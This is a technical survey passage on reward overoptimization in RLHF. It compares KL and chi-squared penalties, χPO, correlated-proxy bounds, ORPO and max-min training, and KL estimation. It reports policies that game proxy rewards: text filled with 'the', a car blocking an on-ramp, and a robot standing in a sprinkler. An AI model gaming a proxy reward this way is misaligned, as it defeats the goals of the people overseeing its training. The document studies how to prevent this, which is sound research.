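Independence makes a short proof possible. Since $e^{(r+e)/\beta} = e^{r/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}$, the optimal policy reweights the true reward and the error separately. The true reward then has the same distribution as if the proxy had no error, and its average rises as $\beta$ falls. In the normal example above it gains $4/\beta$. (The tails must be lighter than every exponential. With an exponential tail, $Z$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.)

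The independence assumption is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy that is correct on average for responses of any given true quality. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a variance of 4. A proxy score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores drives the average true reward towards 1 instead of raising it without limit. (The paper gives the limiting value as 0, but the selection favours the upper end of the mediocre range.)

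This kind of dependence may explain why overoptimization occurs with light-tailed reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may have features that people actively dislike. If so, the favourable theorem does not apply, but the weaker guarantee with $\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ still does.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one derived from Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

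A search for high-scoring token sequences, using a method for finding adversarial inputs, found a best sequence that scored only about 2 points above the average. It was also very unlikely under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, where a tiny divergence produces a huge gain.

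These light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but don't prove it. The 16,000 samples contain little information about one-in-a-million responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Strictly speaking, a reward model with a limited input length cannot have heavy tails, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. If its scores lie in a range of width $B$, the gain is at most $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is of little use if $B$ is very large, so Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

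To show that training can find such policies, they added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO and adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. The proxy reward passed one billion and the responses filled with "the". Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, but it distorts the goal in tasks such as stock trading, where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed.

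Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, list reward-model scores among the places where heavy tails arise, but their source for this is the study by Kwa and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues ran tests with controlled heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that used chosen tokens to exploit reward models. In both, a Rényi divergence penalty kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL and, at order 2, the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a proven weakness of KL limits, but these studies offer little evidence that it causes the overoptimization seen so far.

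### The dispute over whether KL is too weak

A KL penalty can fail because of missing data, even with rewards between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues study direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for $\pi_\beta$ and treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward, so it amounts to fitting a reward and then adopting the optimal KL-penalized policy for it.

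Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a small example of what can go wrong. There are three responses, $a$, $b$ and a useless $c$, and the data consist of one comparison in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(b)$ to $\pi(a)$. It is lowest when $\pi(b) = 0$, no matter how the remaining probability is split between $a$ and $c$. Changing $\beta$ does not affect this.

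The previous section's example from Huang and colleagues shows the role of $\beta$. It has an excellent response with a reward of 1 and a useless one with a reward of 0, each with probability $1/(2n)$. A safe response has probability 1/2 and a reward of 1/2, and all others have a reward of 0. If the $n$ comparisons include neither rare response, the fitted reward may swap their rewards. If it does, then with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1/(2\ln n) \approx 0.054$, the policy gives half its probability to the useless response. It earns 0.25, and even less at a smaller $\beta$, whereas always giving the safe response would earn 0.5.

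Raising $\beta$ to 0.109 reduces the loss in this example to only 0.01, so the example does not by itself rule out every KL penalty. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to do that, but adding a second prompt to the example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose the second prompt has two equally likely responses with plenty of data, whose rewards differ by about $1.3\beta$. A policy with that $\beta$ still chooses the worse response often enough to lose about $0.28\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ loses more. The first prompt keeps $\beta$ above roughly $1/(2\ln n)$, so the worst-case loss shrinks only like $1/\ln n$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million halves this loss, whereas a loss that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues obtain the faster rate by adding a chi-squared penalty.

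A KL penalty can reduce the number of samples that learning requires. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the number needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can grow like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$, provided the data cover every response well. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) used pessimistic reward estimates to get the same rate while requiring coverage of only the optimal policy.

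The two sides prove different things:

| | Huang and colleagues on DPO | Zhao, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | True reward | True reward minus the KL penalty |
| Standard of comparison | Any policy that the data cover well | The best policy under that penalty |
| Reward estimates | Best fit to the data | Lowered where data are thin |

The fast rate comes from the measure of success. The penalized objective is curved around its optimum, so a small mistake in the policy costs an amount proportional to its square. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the estimate, the loss is at most

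$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mid}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ is an unknown policy between the learned one and the optimum. The average squared error typically falls like $1/n$, and so does the loss. Since $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ is unknown, a guarantee ordinarily has to cover every policy it might be. If no estimate exceeds the true reward, however, the average is at most its value under the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

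Coverage can still be expensive. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case the required number of samples is multiplied by the optimal policy's largest probability ratio, which can be as high as $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. The fast rate also disappears when the penalty is weak. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* finds that with $S$ prompts, $A$ responses to each and a largest ratio of $C$, the loss is about

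$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n} \quad\text{for large } \beta, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}} \quad\text{for small } \beta,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, and that no method can do better in the worst case. With one prompt, ten responses, $C = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the change happens at $\beta = 0.1$.

These results do imply something about the true reward. Suppose that a policy $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on the penalized objective. The penalty can only lower a policy's score, so for every other policy $\pi$,

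$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \varepsilon.$$

Setting $\pi = \pi_0$ shows that $\hat\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the starting model. To nearly match a better policy, the developer has to make $\beta$ small, which raises $\varepsilon$. For fixed $C$, the best choice of $\beta$ again gives a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the fast rate does not hold for the true reward.

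Pessimism matters more than the KL penalty in Huang and colleagues' example. Suppose the developer observes rewards directly and lowers the estimate for each response by $\sqrt{4\ln(2SA/\delta)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times that response was observed, as the algorithm in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity* does. The safe response appears about 5,000 times, so at $\delta = 0.05$ its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.44. Unseen responses get an estimate of −1. Even at $\beta = 0.054$, the policy chooses the safe response more than 99.9% of the time.

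Without pessimism, the known fast rates for a KL penalty need either coverage of all policies or a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026). For tasks with several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) similarly finds that its method without pessimism needs a number of samples exponential in both $1/\beta$ and the number of steps, and that adding pessimism removes this exponential dependence.

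Pessimism is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can count observations of each response. Liu and colleagues approximate it by adding an imitation term to DPO that rewards the policy for reproducing good responses from the data. They prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy they compare against. Huang and colleagues object that the proof relies on a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy, and show that the method fails without that condition.

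A more direct approach is to train a pessimistic reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained with an ordinary reward model but worsened those trained with a pessimistic one. This fits the view in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a KL limit restricts the damage from a flawed proxy reward but does not fix the proxy.

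## Chi-squared limits and proxy rewards that correlate with the true one

A chi-squared penalty discourages amplifying a rare response much more strongly than a KL penalty does, because it grows with the probability ratio itself and not just with the ratio's logarithm. The penalty is therefore largest where the data contain the least information about the reward. Two lines of work use this property to prove guarantees. One changes the loss for training on human preferences, and the other covers tasks with many steps and requires only that the proxy reward correlate with the true one. Both keep the reference policy $\mu$ fixed. For a language model, $\mu$ is the starting model, which also generated the responses that people compared.

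### χPO: a preference loss with a chi-squared penalty

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), from Huang and colleagues, is a small change to DPO. It aims for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\Big[\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives the reward that would make a policy optimal:

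$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right) + Z(x), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \ln z.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO uses the same construction with $\ln z$ alone. For a comparison in which people preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$, the χPO loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\Big[\beta\,\phi\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\mu(y_+\mid x)}\Big) - \beta\,\phi\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\mu(y_-\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big),$$

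where clipping keeps the difference within $\pm 2R_{\max}$ for true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

The KL term keeps every probability positive. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy gives some low-reward responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula can no longer recover their rewards. The KL term prevents this by adding $\ln z$, which falls without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Any positive weight on the KL term has this effect.

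The chi-squared term limits how far a response can rise. The probability ratios average to 1 under $\mu$, so at least one response has a ratio of at most 1 and a $\phi$ of at most 1. If the rewards have a range of $R$, no other response can have a $\phi$ above $1 + R/\beta$, and its ratio is therefore at most $1 + R/\beta$. The table compares this with the limit of $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL, for $R = 1$. Its last two columns return to the one-in-a-million response that alone gets a score of 1, by mistake:

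| $\beta$ | Largest ratio, KL | Largest ratio, χPO | New probability, KL | New probability, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 | 2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

The mixed penalty still lets a policy learn where the reference policy has good coverage. The reference policy correctly answers whether 91 is prime 60% of the time. Training with the mixed penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ raises this to 82%, compared with 92% under KL alone. At $\beta = 0.05$, the mixed penalty reduces the chance of a wrong answer to below one in 100 million. A developer can therefore use a small $\beta$ without making the rare mistake common.

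### Why the penalty cancels the reward error

By the chi-squared limit on reward error, the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the error's standard deviation under the reference. Leaving the policy unchanged costs nothing, so the optimal policy's proxy gain must be at least its penalty, which is at least $\tfrac12\beta\chi^2$. Therefore

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\beta\chi^2 - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2} \;\ge\; -\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

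The last step holds for every value of $\chi^2$. For the reward model that overstates a single one-in-a-million response by 10, $\sigma = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the mixed penalty limits the loss of true reward to 0.001, whereas a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ leads to a policy that produces almost nothing except that response. Huang and colleagues prove that a χPO policy is optimal for the mixed objective under its own implied reward, so the argument also applies to χPO, with $\sigma$ measuring the error of the implied reward.

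Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. It makes these assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both responses in each comparison come from $\mu$.
- The set of $M$ candidate policies contains the one that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- For every candidate, the implied rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most $V_{\max}$.

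Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(M/\delta)}{n}} + \beta C^* + \frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\ln(M/\delta)}{\beta n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$. The first term comes from reward errors on the responses that $\pi^*$ would give. The second is the cost of discouraging $\pi^*$, and the third is the overoptimization that the penalty lets through. With the best $\beta$, the total shrinks like $\sqrt{C^*/n}$. The coverage of other policies does not matter, which is the main advantage over DPO.

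The best $\beta$ depends on $C^*$, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from data. A choice that ignores $C^*$ gives a loss proportional to $C^*/\sqrt n$. For the common-token shift over 100 tokens, where the coverage coefficient $C^*$ is 868, that loss is 29 times larger than with the best $\beta$. The theorem supports the choice of penalty, but it can't be used to calculate a numerical bound for a particular training run, because its constant is unspecified and nobody can check whether a neural network can represent the required policy.

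The faster rate greatly reduces the loss in the example where a KL-penalized policy lost 0.25 by overrating a useless response. With the same 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.01$, the policy trained with the mixed penalty gives the useless response 0.24% of the time and the safe one almost always, for a loss of 0.0012. On the example's second prompt, its loss is at most $0.53\beta$, or about 0.005. With 100 million comparisons, $\beta$ can fall to 0.0001 and both losses fall by a factor of 100, while the loss under the best KL penalty only halves.

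The theorem assumes that a reward exists. People's preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no reward fits them. The natural goal in that case is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that good data coverage of this policy is no longer enough. In their construction, no algorithm reliably gets close to it, however many comparisons it has. Their iterative version of χPO has a guarantee in this setting only if the data also cover a strong reply to each policy.

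### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a standard summarization dataset, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three training runs:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
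| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerated long training and a weak penalty much better. Its best result is only 0.7 points above DPO's best, which is well within the noise. Equal values of $\beta$ also favour χPO, because it adds a second penalty on top of the KL term, and its policies did stay closer to the reference in KL. The table includes no run of DPO with a $\beta$ above 0.05, so it does not show how much of the robustness a stronger KL penalty would provide. Four passes at $\beta = 0.05$ hurt χPO too.

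### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

χPO's guarantee requires a reward model fitted to preferences. Many proxies are hand-written, and they can differ from the true reward by large amounts in unusual situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask for less. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\kappa$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. (They write the correlation as $r$, which stands for the true reward here.) Average speed is such a proxy for short journeys, because in ordinary traffic the two go together. *Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference.

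A learned reward with a small error meets the requirement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation $\kappa$ is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most $\epsilon < 1$ times the variance of the true reward. The stronger lower bound $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$ also holds, because no rescaling of the proxy can reduce the mean squared error below $(1-\kappa^2)$ times that variance.

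To derive the bound, put both rewards on a common scale by subtracting their averages under the reference and dividing by their standard deviations there. Call the results $u$ for the true reward and $\hat u$ for the proxy. Let $g$ and $\hat g$ be their averages over the new policy's occupancy measure, so that $g$ is the true gain per step in standard deviations and $\hat g$ is the proxy gain. Now split the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder:

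$$\hat u = \kappa u + w.$$

Under the reference, $w$ is uncorrelated with $u$ and has variance $1-\kappa^2$. Averaging over the new policy gives $\hat g = \kappa g + \mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last term to $\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. Solving for $g$ gives the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$g \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

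Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, obtain a tighter bound by looking for the worst true reward that fits the correlation. Their derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward instead of the proxy leads to the same result:

$$u = \kappa\hat u + v.$$

This time the remainder $v$ is uncorrelated with the *proxy*. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the two occupancies, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(\rho-1)v]$. Subtracting $\hat g\hat u$ from $\rho-1$ changes nothing, because $\hat u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, and it lowers the variance of the first factor from $\chi^2$ to $\chi^2-\hat g^2$. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

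$$g \ge \kappa\hat g - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat g^2}.$$

Some true reward with correlation $\kappa$ makes this an equality, so no better bound exists for the same three numbers. With $\kappa = 0.6$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Proxy gain $\hat g$ | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
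| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of 0.33 under the first bound and 0.60 under the second. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing under either. Both bounds become positive when $\hat g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\chi^2}$, so the tighter one gives a larger guarantee only where the other already gives one. No policy can have a proxy gain above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so for either bound to guarantee a true gain, the proxy gain must exceed a certain share of the largest one possible at a given $\chi^2$. That share is 95% for a correlation of 0.3, 80% for 0.6, 44% for 0.9 and 14% for 0.99.

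Suppose that half of the reference's answers are correct, and that an automatic grader passes 80% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, so it passes half of all answers. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then 0.6. A new policy that gives only passing answers, in their original proportions, has $\chi^2 = 1$ and $\hat g = 1$, and 80% of its answers are correct. The second bound also gives 80%, while the first gives 67%. Another policy could pass every time by giving only the wrong answers that the grader accepts, which make up 10% of the reference's answers. Its proxy gain is still 1, but $\chi^2$ is now 9 and both bounds are negative, which is appropriate because all of its answers are wrong.

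The first bound can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2})/\kappa$. For a given $\chi^2$, this limit falls as the correlation falls, so the factor $1/\kappa$ in the bound doesn't make a poor proxy better. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but the bound isn't positive for any policy. In other problems with the same correlation, maximizing the bound leads to the best policy. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine whether a guaranteed improvement is possible.

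### Why closeness in actions is not enough

The chi-squared divergence in these bounds compares the states the policies reach as well as their actions. Over many steps, the states can matter far more, as in the stay-or-leave example. In the blood glucose simulator Laidlaw and colleagues use, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on this proxy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so their actions stay close, but the simulated patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

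Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of penalties on the divergence between the policies' action distributions, a harmful policy can score better than the reference in some environment. The family includes any increasing function of the KL or chi-squared divergence averaged over steps. The proof uses a stay-or-leave choice like the earlier one. To give the proxy and true rewards a correlation of 0.6, the reference spends 80% of its discounted time in states where the two rewards agree and 20% in the stay-or-leave part. In the stay-or-leave part, the true reward is +1 before leaving and −1 afterwards, while the proxy reward is −1 before leaving and +1 afterwards. The reference leaves with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the harmful policy leaves with twice that probability.

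At $\gamma = 0.99$ the new policy loses 0.066 of true reward per step and gains 0.066 of proxy reward, while the average KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only 0.00026 nats. A KL penalty would need a coefficient above 250 to outweigh the proxy gain. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loss is about the same, but the coefficient would have to be about 2,600. The occupancy penalty from the first bound is 0.12 in both cases, so it outweighs the proxy gain without any adjustment for the horizon.

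In the theorem, the penalty is fixed before the environment is chosen, and the divergence is averaged per step. The *total* KL over a run is a safer measure. In the example, the discounted total is 0.026 nats at both discount factors, and in any environment it is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. Language-model training normally sums KL over tokens, so it already uses the safer form.

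For text, the action and occupancy divergences are equal if the whole response counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two total KL divergences are also equal when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. They expect a difference to appear when agents hold conversations or use tools. But the KL divergences stay equal as long as the state records the full history, because the probabilities of the tool's outputs cancel from the ratio. The equality fails for a coarser state, such as a glucose level that many histories share. The chi-squared divergences differ even for plain text. For the common-token shift, chi-squared sums to 7 over 100 separate tokens but is 867 for the complete response.

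### Training with an occupancy penalty

Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) maximizes the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound suggests $\lambda = \sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, where $\sigma_{\hat r}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. Nobody can compute occupancies directly in a large environment, so ORPO estimates their ratio:

1. Collect runs from the current policy and from the reference.
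2. Train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two sets of state-action pairs apart. With perfect training, its output is the logarithm of the occupancy ratio.
3. Estimate $\chi^2$ as the average ratio over the current policy's runs, minus 1.
4. Lower the reward of each state-action pair in proportion to its estimated ratio.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in four environments, and tested action penalties in those four and in RLHF. In the traffic simulator, a policy trained without a penalty learned to stop a car on the on-ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast but blocked the cars behind it. The proxy for pandemic control leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. For RLHF, the proxy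 was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and the occupancy rows compare state-action pairs:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
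| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

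The evidence for occupancy penalties is strongest on the glucose task, where neither action penalty improved on the reference and both occupancy penalties came close to training on the true reward. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In RLHF, the difference is 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the median win rate against the starting model was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The chi-squared runs all stayed between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one of the five KL runs collapsed to 11.9%. This is some evidence that chi-squared is more stable, but it rests on a single bad run. On the pandemic task, KL between states alone did best, at −10.24.

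These experiments test the penalty rather than the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues picked each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer would not have. The best coefficient for traffic was a fifth of $\sigma_{\hat r}$, a value the formula gives only for a correlation of 0.98. In RLHF, they penalized $\chi^2$ itself rather than its square root.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

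Liu and colleagues train a policy to maximize the tighter bound directly. Their method, called max-min, thus prepares for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They chose the correlation by a grid search for the best worst-case result, arriving at 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two. The table shows average true rewards over five training runs (in thousands for glucose) and worst-case rewards on a scale where the reference scores 0:

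| Environment | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min improved the worst case in every environment, often by a large margin. It did better than ORPO on the actual true reward in two environments and worse in three. When Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each correlation level for the traffic and pandemic environments, max-min policies had higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of levels.

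Every worst-case figure is negative, however, so the bound does not certify any of these policies as better than its reference. Leaving the policy unchanged would have scored 0, so the training did not reach the maximum of its objective. Even if the traffic correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the worst case for the max-min policy would still be −22.

Assuming more about the true reward helps. In a second version, the true reward must be a nonnegative weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. A developer can then see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy neglects. With the proxy's features, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 with the features the true reward uses, some of which were absent in training.

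### Unvisited states and unknown correlations

Both bounds require the reference policy to visit, at least occasionally, every state that the new policy visits. In states the reference never visits, the correlation does not limit the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. ORPO's traffic policy spent 0.04% of its time in such states. Liu and colleagues leave those runs out of their worst-case figures, so the real worst case for that policy is even lower than −19,600. Training the discriminator for longer halved the time spent in unvisited states, and the max-min policy spent none there. For the tomato task, a correlation of 0.2 gave a better worst case than the chosen 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37), but the policy spent about 200 times as long in unvisited states as it did with 0.4.

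Detecting no visits is weak evidence that there were none, because the discriminator may miss them. Liu and colleagues detected none on the pandemic and glucose tasks, and they suggest the network may have been unable to recognize rare events. They prove that the sampling error in the estimated ratio shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. This limits the average error in the ratio, but $\chi^2$ depends on the ratio's square and can come almost entirely from a few extreme values. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate $\chi^2$. If 1% of a policy's visits have a ratio of 10,000, they contribute about 100 to $\chi^2$, and the trimmed estimate can miss all of it.

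The correlation is also unknown, since measuring it requires true rewards. With 100 independently labelled examples and a measured correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval for roughly normal scores runs from 0.46 to 0.71. Over that interval, the share of the largest possible proxy gain that a policy must reach ranges from 70% to 89%. Rare errors make the correlation even harder to estimate. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward model with one large error on a one-in-a-million response has a correlation of 0.9998. A sample that misses the error gives a correlation of 1, for which the formula sets the penalty to zero.

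For language models, a correlation computed across all prompts can also be misleading. Suppose that differences between easy and hard prompts account for 90% of the variance in both rewards, that the rewards agree perfectly on these differences, and that they are unrelated among responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation is 0.9, but the proxy contains no information about which response is better. The bound remains valid because a policy cannot change its prompts, which limits it to 32% of the largest proxy gain, less than the 44% the bound requires to guarantee a true improvement. To judge whether a proxy is worth optimizing, a developer should subtract each prompt's average from both rewards before computing the correlation.

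## Checking a fine-tuning run against the bounds

Averages over typical responses are easy to estimate from samples, but several of the bounds depend on rare responses or on the worst context a model could reach. An auditor therefore has to keep track of which inputs are measured and which are assumed. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the reference policy for each claim. For a single update it is the rollout policy, and for the whole run it is the starting model. For reward errors it is the policy that wrote the labelled responses.
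2. Measure drift over complete responses, and report how it varies between prompts. Multiply any per-token figure by the response length, since 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.
3. Draw fresh responses to the same prompts from the reference and the new policy, obtain true labels for both sets, and compare the average reward errors.
4. Compute every bound for which there are inputs, and list the assumptions behind each.
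5. Mark the vacuous ones.
6. Decide whether to continue, stop, collect new labels or retrain the reward model.

### Estimating KL divergence

The simplest estimate of KL samples responses from the new policy and averages the log-ratio of their probabilities under the new and reference policies. It is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace each token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. This estimate has the same average, is never negative and never has a higher variance. It adds little computation, because both models produce full next-token distributions anyway.

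One test of the estimators used 512 prompts and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, the simple estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the improved one reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. A third estimator, common in RLHF software, adds the inverse probability ratio minus 1 to each log-ratio, which makes every term non-negative. It gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

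The added term should in theory average zero, but here it averaged −0.48, so the inverse ratio averaged 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability. It could also come from a sample missing negative reviews, which have enormous inverse ratios because the starting model often wrote them and the new policy seldom does.

### What a sample cannot settle

Chi-squared is much harder to estimate. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent yes-or-no tokens, and fine-tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats and the coverage coefficient is 2.8 million. Half of that coefficient comes from responses with at least 85 yeses, which make up one in 2,500 of the new policy's responses and about two in 10 trillion of the reference's. A sample of 1,000 responses from the new policy usually contains none of them, so the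 estimate is usually far too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the true value can also be infinite when KL is finite. So although a large chi-squared estimate is a warning, a small one isn't evidence that the new policy is safe.

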